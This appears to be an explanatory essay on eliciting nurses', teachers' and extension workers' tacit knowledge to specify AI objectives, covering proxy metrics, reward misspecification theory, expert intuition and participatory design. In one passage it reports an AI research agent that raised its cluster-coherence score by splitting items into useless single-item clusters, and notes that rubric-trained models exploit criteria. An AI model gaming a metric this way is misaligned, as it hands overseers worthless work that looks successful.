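# Eliciting practitioners' tacit knowledge to specify what an AI system should value

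## What practitioners know that a system's objective leaves out

An AI system's objective is what its developers build it to score well on, such as a number, a list of criteria, or a set of written rules. Practitioners are people who already do the work the system will affect, such as nurses, teachers, managers of health programmes, or extension workers (advisers who bring agricultural knowledge to farmers and report farmers' problems to researchers). They usually know of considerations that the objective omits, but often cannot list them when a developer asks. Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting this knowledge from a person in a form that others can use.

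In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began putting a small chest sensor called BioButton on patients in its bone marrow transplant unit. Its maker, BioIntelliSense, said it captures up to 1,440 sets of vital signs per patient per day, including resting heart rate, resting respiratory rate and skin temperature, and that software sends notifications of significant changes. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the nurses heard that the device could help detect haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain) early, a particular danger for these patients. But Melissa Beebe, who has nursed at UC Davis Health for 17 years, told the magazine that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in a stroke. The earlier signs are that the patient is hard to rouse, slurs words or has trouble with balance, and BioButton measures none of them.

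The vital signs are a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want, in this case that no patient gets worse unnoticed. The sensor takes 1,440 readings a day, or one a minute, but more frequent readings would not have helped because the missing signs were of a different kind. UC Davis Health stopped using the device after about a year. Beebe said nurses were noticing the really sick patients much faster than the alerts did, while the hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Beebe was also the union representative who had questioned the device before it arrived, and the article gives no count of strokes caught or missed, so the case is an illustration of the problem rather than a reliable measure of it.

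*Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a similar case in agricultural advice, where a language-model system in Ghana drafts crop-protection reports for extension workers to check before farmers see them. The extension workers edited 19 of the 135 reports under review, mostly to change the choice of local pesticide brand, the safety limits or the field inspection instructions. In a questionnaire, they said they had noticed AI mistakes, or mismatches with local pesticide guidelines, in nearly half of cases. The two figures measure different things and do not agree closely, but the edits concern what a farmer in that district can buy and safely use.

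### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Beebe could name the signs of a stroke, but other things she knows are harder to explain. She speaks of a feeling that a patient is not right, which may come only from how the skin looks or feels. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, describes seeing that someone is unwell when neither the laboratory results nor the monitor shows it. This is tacit knowledge, which a person shows in what they do or recognise but has not stated or cannot state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Faces are the standard example. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but very few could describe that friend well enough for a stranger to do it.

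In a 1945 paper, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing truths about it. If he is right, a developer who asks a good teacher for the rules she follows may be asking for something that does not exist. She may offer some rules to be polite, but they may not explain how she teaches.

The most useful way to divide tacit knowledge when specifying an objective is the sociologist Harry Collins's, which sorts it by why it has stayed unspoken. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words with some effort, but nobody asked for it, or the person who has it assumed that everyone knew. Beebe's stroke signs were of this kind until she raised them. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. The person who has it cannot describe it, but Collins thinks researchers could in principle describe it from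 outside. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a group. His example is the rules for using a language properly, which he sees no way of writing out because they depend on how the group lives and change as it does.

Relational knowledge can go into a written objective once someone draws it out, and somatic knowledge can go in after study. In the 1980s, engineers at Matsushita (now Panasonic) could not get a home bread machine to knead properly. Ikuko Tanaka, from the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, which an interview might not have revealed. The engineers then needed about a year of trials to build a machine that did the same.

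Collective knowledge is the hard case, and an experienced health worker's sense of when a village will take advice as an insult is probably an example. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the articulability gap widens as more people take part in a judgement. This gap is the part of people's shared judgement that a trained model can predict but written criteria cannot. They regard the widening as consistent with Collins but do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge.

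### Earlier attempts to get knowledge out of experts

Computer scientists met this difficulty long before machine learning became dominant. Expert systems, which boomed commercially in the 1980s, were programs that held a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down the answers as if-then statements, ran the program on cases and went back to the specialist with the failures. By 1983 advocates were claiming that such systems equalled or surpassed human experts at complex tasks. But acquiring the rules was so slow and expensive that builders called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Specialists tended to describe textbook procedure and leave out the exceptions, even though knowing those exceptions was what made them specialists.

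Machine learning eased the bottleneck by learning from examples, so nobody has to write down how to recognise a tumour or parse a sentence. It helped less with deciding what counts as a good result. Someone still has to decide that, in words or numbers or by choosing whose judgements the system learns from, and the people who decide are often not the ones who know the work.

Participatory design is one answer to the question of who should decide what an AI system values. The people who will use a system, or whom it will affect, share in the design decisions, though designers remain responsible for the result. The approach has roots in Scandinavian projects with trade unions in the 1960s and 1970s. In practice, the degree of sharing varies a great deal. Beebe used a right in her union's contract to request a formal discussion before BioButton arrived, but by her account the hospital's leaders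 had few clear answers to the nurses' questions, which makes this consultation at most. At Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed a tool to predict which patients would develop bedsores. The hospital built it, and she now trains her colleagues to use it. Giving practitioners a say in the design overlaps with eliciting what they know, but a team can do either without the other.

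### The forms an objective takes

An objective in machine learning takes several forms. The table lists them with invented examples for a service that sends advice to farmers.

| Form | What it is | Invented example | What a person has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | A rule that gives a number to each outcome, which training or planning then tries to maximise | 0.7 × yield + 0.3 × soil health | Which outcomes count, and the weight of each |
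| Rubric | A list of criteria, often weighted, by which a person or a model grades an answer | "Names a product on sale in the district: 3 points" | The criteria, the points, and who or what does the grading |
| Written principles | General statements against which a model judges answers during training, sometimes called a constitution | "Do not press a farmer to take on debt" | The wording, and which principle yields when two conflict |
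| Constraint | A limit that the system must respect whatever it gains elsewhere | Never advise more than the dose on the label | Where the limit lies, and who may set it aside |
| Evaluation metric | A quantity by which developers judge the finished system | Share of farmers who follow the advice | What to measure, and what to leave unmeasured |

Setting the weights in a reward function involves a judgement of value. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a paper on tuning rewards, reports a study in which 11 people who work in reinforcement learning (training by reward) were asked to set the weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The weights had to match the preferences of a domain expert, who cared most about touching down on the target pad. The default weights in this task differ vastly in scale from one feature to the next, so equal weights do not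 work and choosing by hand is difficult. Six of the participants also saw a score of how well the preferences implied by their weights agreed with the expert's. Unlike the work of a district health office, this toy problem has a single expert and one clear priority.

Developers can also train a reward model, which learns from examples of human judgement to score a system's outputs. They must then choose whose judgements to include. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics have much in common, and that the separate groups of researchers who study them could learn from each other. The difference hardly matters to a practitioner, since a consideration missing from either will go unrewarded or unnoticed.

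A program can check some criteria, but others need a reader. Spangher and colleagues give the example of a scientific paper: a program can check whether the experiments reproduce, a written criterion can cover whether the paper includes comparisons with appropriate baselines, and possibly neither can capture how elegant the presentation is. They expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into criteria, but found that written criteria captured most of what people agree on in jokes. Even people who study the question cannot reliably guess what can be written down.

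A system's objective can leave out constraints that practitioners know about, and it often reaches them as an order. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an AI-generated alert flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, so he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume.

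SEP-1, a national quality measure for American hospitals, has a similar problem, though Scientific American does not connect it with Hart's hospital. *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* explains that SEP-1 requires 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, or 1.8 litres for a 60-kilogram patient, and that a hospital that misses one element fails the whole measure. A physician may give less fluid if the record states the reason precisely enough. This exception is meant for patients like Hart's, but the all-or-nothing scoring makes it risky to use.

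Hart's objection may still be a poor general rule. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* reviews many observational studies and trials in which septic patients with kidney or heart failure received the standard dose. These patients did not differ significantly from others in deaths, time on a ventilator or length of stay. Hart could still have been right about the woman in front of him. A practitioner's observation is a candidate for the objective, and a team has to check it against outcomes like any other claim.

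### Why one missing consideration can do great harm

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, there is no limit to the loss from optimizing an objective that covers most, but not all, of what matters.

The model has a human and a robot, which stand for any designer and any AI system. The world has L attributes that the human cares about, and her utility U increases with each of them. A resource constraint C also increases with each attribute, so once the resources are fully in use, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has some lowest possible value. The human cannot list everything she cares about, so the robot receives a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot then changes the world step by step within the constraint, raising the proxy as high as possible.

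They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. A pilot that ends during the early rise will therefore look like a success.

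A preliminary theorem shows that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out settles at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase something in the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

The main theorem gives two conditions under which this hurts the human. First, for any level of utility u, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as u must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall low enough. When the first condition holds, then for any u, however low, there is a threshold such that if the attribute can fall that far, optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below. This is true whichever algorithm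 the robot uses and whichever attributes the human picked for the proxy. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less utility for the resource it uses, and the addition shrinks towards zero. Most things that practitioners care about plausibly behave like this.

An invented example illustrates the second condition. An extension service has ten hours of advice to give and spends *a* hours on yield and *b* hours on soil health. The value to the farmer is √*a* + √*b*. An even split gives √5 + √5, or 4.47. A system rewarded only for yield will spend all ten hours on it and produce √10, or 3.16, which is about 29 per cent less. The value could instead be ln *a* + ln *b*, with natural logarithms in place of the square roots.

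| Hours on yield (a) | Hours on soil (b) | Value with roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

Both versions have the same reward and produce the same behaviour, but they differ in how bad the outcome can get for the soil. With square roots, the soil's contribution cannot fall below zero, which limits how low the total can go. With logarithms there is no such limit, and each tenfold cut in the hours spent on soil lowers the total by another 2.3 points, for a gain in yield that soon becomes negligible. A developer looking only at yield could not tell which version applied, but an extension worker who has seen exhausted land might. The table also suggests a safeguard that sacrifices little yield. With square roots, guaranteeing a single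 hour for soil recovers almost two thirds of the loss.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews. The summary of them, NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), records doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings and a complaint that the conditions are hard to understand. One reviewer roughly restated the theorem as saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. Stated that way, the result sounds less surprising and depends heavily on the second condition. Real systems also stop short of the limit the theorem describes. The theorem is best taken as a guide to which omissions are dangerous, namely those that compete with the target for the same resources and can go very wrong.

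One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to limit the robot's impact so that it leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on the proxy is then a true gain. They concede that this is difficult, because there are presumably many unmentioned attributes and nobody has a list of them.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals the human looks at the state of the world and then gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This guarantees nothing against a robot that wrecks one attribute for a trivial gain in another, so the model includes the assumption that the robot does not waste resources. Improvement is then certain for a short time if the proxy consists of the attributes the human cares about most at that moment and the robot does not change the world faster than she can react. In the invented example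 with square roots, suppose that the service starts with eight hours on yield and two on soil. A little more time on soil is then worth twice as much as the same time on yield, so the service should reward soil health for now. At five hours each, extra time is worth the same on either, and rewarding soil any further would repeat the original mistake in the other direction. In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best attainable state.

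All this assumes that a human sees the whole state at each review, including the attributes nobody measures. In a real organisation, a practitioner is likely to come closest to this, and she has to be asked more than once because what matters most changes as the system acts.

Better engineering alone will not remove the need to elicit practitioners' knowledge. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts cannot provide for every circumstance, and the paper urges AI researchers to treat misspecified rewards as a similarly fundamental problem. Human employees fill the gaps in their contracts by considering what their community would regard as wrong, and the paper argues that AI systems will need technical tools to do the same. Much of what these systems would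 have to learn is what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge.

A measure that leaves out a consideration can fail under pressure. This is one example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In its popular form, the law says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

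AI agents can raise their scores in ways that make the result worse, and language models trained against a rubric can exploit its criteria in much the same way. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports on an agent that ran machine-learning experiments to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent was scored on how coherent the clusters were. It raised coherence by making more and finer clusters, until the deep levels of the hierarchy held single items and the result was useless. The engineers then limited the number of levels and added a metric for usability, but in 15 runs and more than 150 iterations the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. They concluded that the trade-off was structural and that tuning would not remove it, so somebody has to decide how much of each criterion to give up.

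## Choosing whom to ask, and on which questions

Long experience does not by itself make a person's judgement reliable, and someone who is reliable on one question may be little more reliable than an outsider on the next. A team that wants to fill the gaps in an objective therefore has to choose people question by question. The most useful guide to this comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were often very good. They set out what they agreed on in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

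### When experience deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) treats skilled intuition as a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back what the expert has learned from similar cases, often without her knowing what the cue was. Such intuition is reliable only under two conditions. What a person can observe must have a stable relationship to what happens next, and she must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback, so that she can learn which cues to rely on. A burning building usually shows some sign before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether he read the sign correctly. Someone who picks shares has no comparable cues to learn from, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

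Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he infected his patients and his hunches kept coming true.

How sure people feel is a poor guide to how accurate their judgments are. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

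Kahneman and Klein believe that most professionals have skill in some of their tasks and little in others, a pattern they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well and be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, so a job title is not enough to decide whom to ask about a given question.

They did not write about teachers, extension workers or managers of health programmes. The table below applies their two conditions to invented questions from these jobs. The verdicts are reasoned guesses, and a team that knows the local work will probably need to change some of them.

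| Practitioner | Question | Regular cues | Feedback | Trust in her experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Has this pupil understood fractions? | Yes, in answers and written work | Within minutes, many times a day | High |
| Teacher | Would this pupil gain from repeating the year? | Some | She never sees the alternative | Low without comparative studies |
| Teacher | Which of these 11-year-olds will do well at university? | Weak | Years later, if ever | Very low |
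| Extension worker | Is an insect or a lack of nitrogen damaging this crop? | Yes | Within weeks, if she goes back | High if she revisits |
| Extension worker | Will this farmer follow the advice? | Fairly regular | At the next visit | Fairly high |
| Extension worker | What will maize sell for next year? | Weak | Clear, but once a season | Very low |
| Health-programme manager | Will clinic staff fill in another form? | Yes | Within weeks | High |
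| Health-programme manager | Which clinics will run out of vaccine this month? | Yes, in deliveries and past use | Monthly | High, though a formula may do as well |
| Health-programme manager | Did last year's campaign reduce child deaths? | Weak, since deaths have many causes | Late and easy to misread | Low without outcome data |

The manager can make the same mistake as the physician. Suppose she thinks well of clinics that send their reports on time and gives them extra staff. Those clinics will probably improve, and she will conclude that punctual reports are the mark of a good clinic. It helps to ask any candidate how she finds out when her judgments on a topic are wrong. If she cannot say, her years in the job are a weaker reason to trust her on that topic.

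### Forecasts, and what ought to count

Even where regular cues exist, a simple formula may use them better than a person. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical models. Kahneman and Klein report that the models were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, most from clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas and other mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

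Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, since people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Kahneman and Klein add that most of these tasks were noisy or very complex, and that the formulas were often wrong too. The formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting academic performance at college, which is another reason to doubt a teacher's forecasts about university. A team that needs a forecast and has good records should usually fit a formula and ask practitioners which variables belong in it.

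This evidence bears much less on what ought to count. To compare a clinician with a formula, a researcher must first choose an outcome for both to predict. A formula may predict length of hospital stay almost perfectly, but that doesn't show that length of stay was the right thing to care about. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building a formula include a measurable criterion and confidence that the list of variables is adequate. Practitioners can help with both before any formula exists.

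In practice the two kinds of claim come mixed together. A teacher may say that homework should count for less because it makes weaker pupils give up. She is claiming both that it matters whether pupils give up and that homework makes weaker pupils do so. A team should write these claims down separately and check the causal one against evidence. Adam Hart's objection to the fluids also combined a concern for the patient's lungs with a prediction of what the fluid would do to them.

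### What only patients, farmers and pupils can say

Meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions does not show that a person is right about values. A nurse, for example, will never get feedback showing that she correctly judged how much pain an extra month of life is worth. The patient has a better claim to answer that question, because the patient is the one who would live through that month and bear the pain.

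Practitioners are authoritative about their work, such as what a clinic with two nurses can manage in a morning or where a procedure breaks down. The people they serve know how they themselves are affected. A farmer knows what a failed crop would do to her household, and a pupil knows whether praise in front of the class is welcome or mortifying. An extension worker or teacher can give evidence of these effects by reporting what she has seen, but her report should not settle how much the effects count.

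Professional training may not make up for a lack of direct experience. *What Makes An Expert?* (Díaz and Smith, 2024) describes a 2019 study by Patton and colleagues in which social work graduate students and community members labelled Twitter posts that might predict offline violence. The community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed, even though community members had trained the students for the task. Díaz and Smith note that the effect on the resulting model is unclear.

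Development teams often let someone else speak for the people affected. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, found educators playing children in a robot project and actors playing patients in the design of a health counselling bot. One researcher in financial services relied on policymakers to summarise what affected users were saying. Another, who worked on social welfare, pointed out that children cannot legally make the decisions concerned. Even so, children can say what a lesson was like. When the people affected cannot be asked, as with infants, a team can use several stand-ins with different interests and mark their answers as second-hand.

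### Front-line staff and their managers

Managers and the people below them see different parts of the work, and they may want different things from a system. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed a team of AI developers for four years at a large fashion company they call Weave. One project was to build a tool for scheduling staff in about 180 shops that would raise sales relative to payroll costs.

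Finance managers watched payroll as a percentage of sales and suspected that store managers with high percentages lacked skill. District managers wanted staff on the floor when customers were likely to come in. Store managers cared most about the morale of their senior full-time staff. They always gave these staff 40 hours a week, although the contract allowed as few as 30.

The developers soon dropped the store managers' concern because they thought nobody else would accept it as part of good scheduling. Under pressure to finish, they built what the finance team wanted, largely because that team had been the most involved. In a trial in 20 shops, the tool changed neither revenue nor costs. Store managers seemed to ignore it, and executives scrapped it.

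Nobody tested whether protecting senior staff's hours is good for a shop, so the store managers may have been wrong. But the developers chose the objective by noticing who was easiest to please. The finance managers could compare every shop in the region, which no store manager could do, but they had only a ratio and had to guess the reasons for it. A team would do well to ask managers who can compare sites where results differ, and then ask front-line staff why.

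The same developers had succeeded shortly before with a tool for Weave's allocators, the ten people who decided how much stock each shop received. The allocators alone controlled this task, spent most of their time on it and did it in much the same way, so a few interviews gave a consistent picture. Scheduling, by contrast, was a small part of a store manager's job, and several groups had a say in it. It also varied from shop to shop, since some had two people on shift and others more than seventy on the roster. The developers had planned to interview nine store managers but reached five. Two projects at one company cannot establish a general rule, but district health work and agricultural extension probably resemble the scheduling project more closely, so a team in those fields should expect the groups involved to disagree about the objective.

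### How developers define and use experts

Developers often don't explain whom they count as an expert. Díaz and Smith reviewed 112 machine-learning papers with terms such as "domain expert" in their titles. They found no explicit criteria in 51 of them, and could not infer any for 29 of those. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Authors who did state a basis for expertise tended to cite education or professional standing.

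Most of these experts labelled data, supplied facts or tried out a finished system. Díaz and Smith found only four cases where experts helped decide what an algorithm should predict and how people should use it. They searched by title alone and regard their findings as a snapshot, but four is very few for the stage at which a missing consideration is probably easiest to add.

Field workers may fare worse. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 developers building AI for low-resource settings, where farmers, radiologists and other domain experts play a crucial part in collecting data. The developers treated these experts as data collectors and gave them standardised, repeatable tasks. When the data were poor, developers blamed the experts' work practices and described the experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant. These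 interviews are better evidence of the developers' attitudes than of why the data were poor. An extension worker who leaves a box empty may be careless, but the form may also have no place for what she saw in the field. In that case, the empty box is a sign that the developers have missed a consideration, and they won't learn what it is by telling her to fill in the form properly.

### How much power participants get

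Delgado and colleagues sort participation into four modes by how much the participants decide. Suppose a team is writing a rubric for advice to farmers. The team consults extension workers if it asks them to rank criteria that developers wrote, and includes them if they debate those criteria. It collaborates with them if they help draft alternatives and the team then chooses among them. Extension workers own the process if they decide what the rubric is for, how to write it and what goes into it.

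To see which modes of participation were common, Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design AI, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. They found that most projects only consulted people.

| What participants did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Worked with the team more than once | 18 |
| Had input into the model type, features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
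| Helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Stayed involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Could rule out AI as the solution | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of the method, since Delgado and colleagues looked only for AI projects. The sample also stops in 2023 and leaves out journals and policy reports. Even so, nine in ten of these projects gave participants no say in the model or its objective, though their authors had set out to involve people. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In the interviews, researchers blamed targets from senior management and a lack of time and money.

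Some critics think this kind of participation can be just for show. Delgado and colleagues cite Sloane and colleagues, who distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. They argue that people who merely supply data may be participating in name only, and that such involvement can strengthen the power relations it was supposed to challenge. Birhane and colleagues point out that a person can belong to a group without participating in it. Díaz and Smith report that Birhane and colleagues also see a particular risk of exploitation when the main aim is to improve a system's performance. Teams that elicit knowledge for a reward function usually have that aim, so the criticism applies to them.

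Several of Delgado's interviewees said that some participation is better than none. One admitted often using "participatory" to mean two hours, but argued that getting closer to what people need was still a gain. This person said full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, which would leave them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man, though they do not think every project must hand ownership to participants. They also reject the idea that some participation is always better than none, because a token exercise can harm the people in it or take the place of something better.

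A team may learn of a symptom that a sensor misses after just two hours with a nurse, but the meeting is just for show if nothing she says could change the objective, or if the team later presents it as shared control. It helps if the team writes down, before the first meeting, which decisions are still open and what would persuade it to change or abandon the project.

### A selection procedure

A development team can turn all this into a short procedure.

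1. List the questions before choosing any people. Mark each one as a forecast, a question about how the work is done, or a question about what should matter.
2. For forecasts, look for past records and try a formula first. For questions about the work, check that the job offers regular cues and clear feedback on that particular question.
3. For questions about what should matter, ask the people affected as well as the practitioners, and label any answer that comes from a stand-in.
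4. Ask colleagues whom they would want beside them on a difficult case. Kahneman and Klein say that such peer judgements can separate excellent practitioners from mediocre ones with the same years of service, provided that real results lie behind the reputation. Do not rely on a manager's nominations alone.
5. Recruit from every group that does or oversees the task, and from the settings that differ most, such as the largest clinic and the most remote one.
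6. Record who took part, on which questions, why the team chose them and what they could change.

The team has to agree terms with each practitioner before the work starts. Díaz and Smith found that papers rarely mentioned pay. A reasonable minimum is the person's normal wage for all the hours they give, plus the cost of cover while they are away. A farmer who gives up a day during planting may lose much more than a day's wage, and the payment should reflect that.

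A development team should offer people credit but let them decline it. Some will want their names on the rubric they helped write, but others will need anonymity to speak freely. One store manager at Weave admitted to entering a random number in the company's staffing model and adjusting it until the payroll figure reached its 5 per cent target. The team needs to hear about practices like this, and people will stop mentioning them if their managers can trace who said what.

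Consent has to cover how the system may affect participants' jobs. The allocators at Weave were keen to help because the tool concerned the core of their work. By December 2023 the company employed about half as many allocators, which Narayanan and colleagues connect with the tool's success. The tool needed far less human involvement than the allocators had perhaps imagined. Their supervisor had also told them by email to offer the developers time for interviews, which made it hard to refuse. A team should explain the possible effects on staffing before the first interview, get any promises from the employer in writing, and let people decline without their manager finding out.

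## Drawing out knowledge from past cases, live work and recorded decisions

Teams that ask practitioners directly what matters in their work usually get general answers. A teacher may say that every child should feel confident, and an extension worker may say that farmers need advice they can use. Both answers are true, but a developer could have written them without talking to a practitioner.

### Why a direct question yields little

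People are often wrong about what shaped their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position might have influenced the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

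Nisbett and Wilson think that people mostly explain a choice by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking inward. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a distressing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some students' version left out the description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it guessed that it would have had much the same effect as those readers reported. If practitioners explain themselves in this way, a team that asks them for general reasons may learn only what an outsider would have guessed.

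Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of one related experiment found clear evidence that people had some access to those processes. Most participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were students or shoppers, and few had long practice at what they were judging.

Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people's reports of what influenced them tend to be accurate when the influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause. In their experiments, people knew what they had seen and chosen, but misjudged how what they saw had affected their choice. An interviewer should therefore spend most of the time on what a practitioner saw and did in a particular case, and treat the reasons she gives as hypotheses.

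### The critical decision method

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, think and decide while they work. One of the best known is the critical decision method, which Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. The interviewer goes through a single real incident several times with the person who handled it, looking for something different each time.

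The following interview is invented. Esther is an extension worker in a district where most families grow maize. Her service is building a system to advise them, and its objective is the harvest in kilograms per hectare.

The interviewer first asks Esther for a time when she gave advice that a new colleague would not have given. If he asked about routine visits, she would mostly describe the official procedure, whereas a case like this should depend on something she has learned. Esther remembers a widow with one hectare. The district recommends a high-yielding hybrid maize, but Esther told the widow to plant it on only a third of her field and keep the local variety on the rest.

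On the second pass, Esther and the interviewer build a timeline. In her first version, she arrived, looked at the soil and gave her advice. The interviewer marks these events along a line on a sheet of paper and asks what happened in between. Esther says she walked round the back of the house to look at the grain store before she went to the field, and then talked to the widow about her family. He also asks what she was planning to say at each moment. She arrived intending to recommend the hybrid for the whole field. The decision points are the two times she changed her mind, to half the field after seeing the store and to a third after the conversation.

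In the third pass, the interviewer goes through each decision point and asks what she noticed and why it mattered. In the store, she saw fine dust under last season's cobs, which means weevils. The hybrid has softer grain than the local maize, so weevils get through it faster, and the widow's food would run out in January, months before the next harvest. In the conversation, she heard that the eldest son had left to work in town. The hybrid needs fertiliser, which also feeds the weeds, so somebody has to weed the field twice, and the widow could not do that alone.

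In the last pass, the interviewer changes one fact at a time and asks what Esther would have advised instead.

| What if... | Esther's advice | What the answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| the widow had a sealed metal silo? | Hybrid on two thirds | Storage matters, but labour still limits her |
| the son were still at home? | Hybrid on half | Labour matters, but storage still limits her |
| she had both? | Hybrid on the whole field | Esther has no general objection to the hybrid |
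| the price of maize doubled? | Still a third | The widow grows maize to eat |

The interview ends with two considerations that the yield metric leaves out: how long the harvest will keep in the farmer's store, and whether the household has enough people to weed at the right time. A kilogram of maize adds the same amount to the metric even if weevils eat it before the family can. Esther might never have mentioned either consideration if the interviewer had asked what makes good advice, because she left out the grain store even when she first described the visit.

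Esther's "what if" answers are the weakest part because she is predicting her own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson report that people who had only been told about experiments on helping strangers predicted that bystanders would not affect whether they themselves helped. In the experiments, bystanders made people less likely to help. The team should check what Esther advised on farms she has visited where the family did have a silo. It should also ask a crop scientist whether weevils really prefer the hybrid.

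The choice of incident can mislead too. People remember dramatic cases and cases where they turned out to be right, so a team should ask for some that went badly.

Researchers have often studied nurses this way. In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Miletello (1995) looked at how neonatal intensive care nurses detect necrotising enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a baby's bowel and kills 20 to 40 per cent of those who get it. Early detection is critical, but the first signs are subtle and a nurse can easily mistake them for an immature digestive system. Some signs suggest trouble only when they occur together. A checklist that scores each sign separately may give similar scores to a baby with two harmless signs and a baby with a dangerous pair, so the interviewer needs to ask which signs matter only in combination, and the team should record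 them that way.

The review *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* found 11 articles from eight separate studies. Five of the studies looked for the cues and factors that nurses use, for example to predict aggression in patients with brain injuries. The other three examined the complexity of acute care and the stress and decision-making of nurse managers. The studies show that the method can bring out what nurses notice, but not that patients do better under a system built from the answers.

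### Watching the work and thinking aloud

Interviews only capture what practitioners remember and think worth mentioning, so observation is better for finding habits too familiar to come up. An observer in a rural clinic might see a nurse copy every computer entry into a paper register because the power fails most afternoons. She probably wouldn't mention this in an interview, but a system that rewards clinics for fast data entry would penalise her for the time it takes. The Osaka baker's twist of the dough was a similar case.

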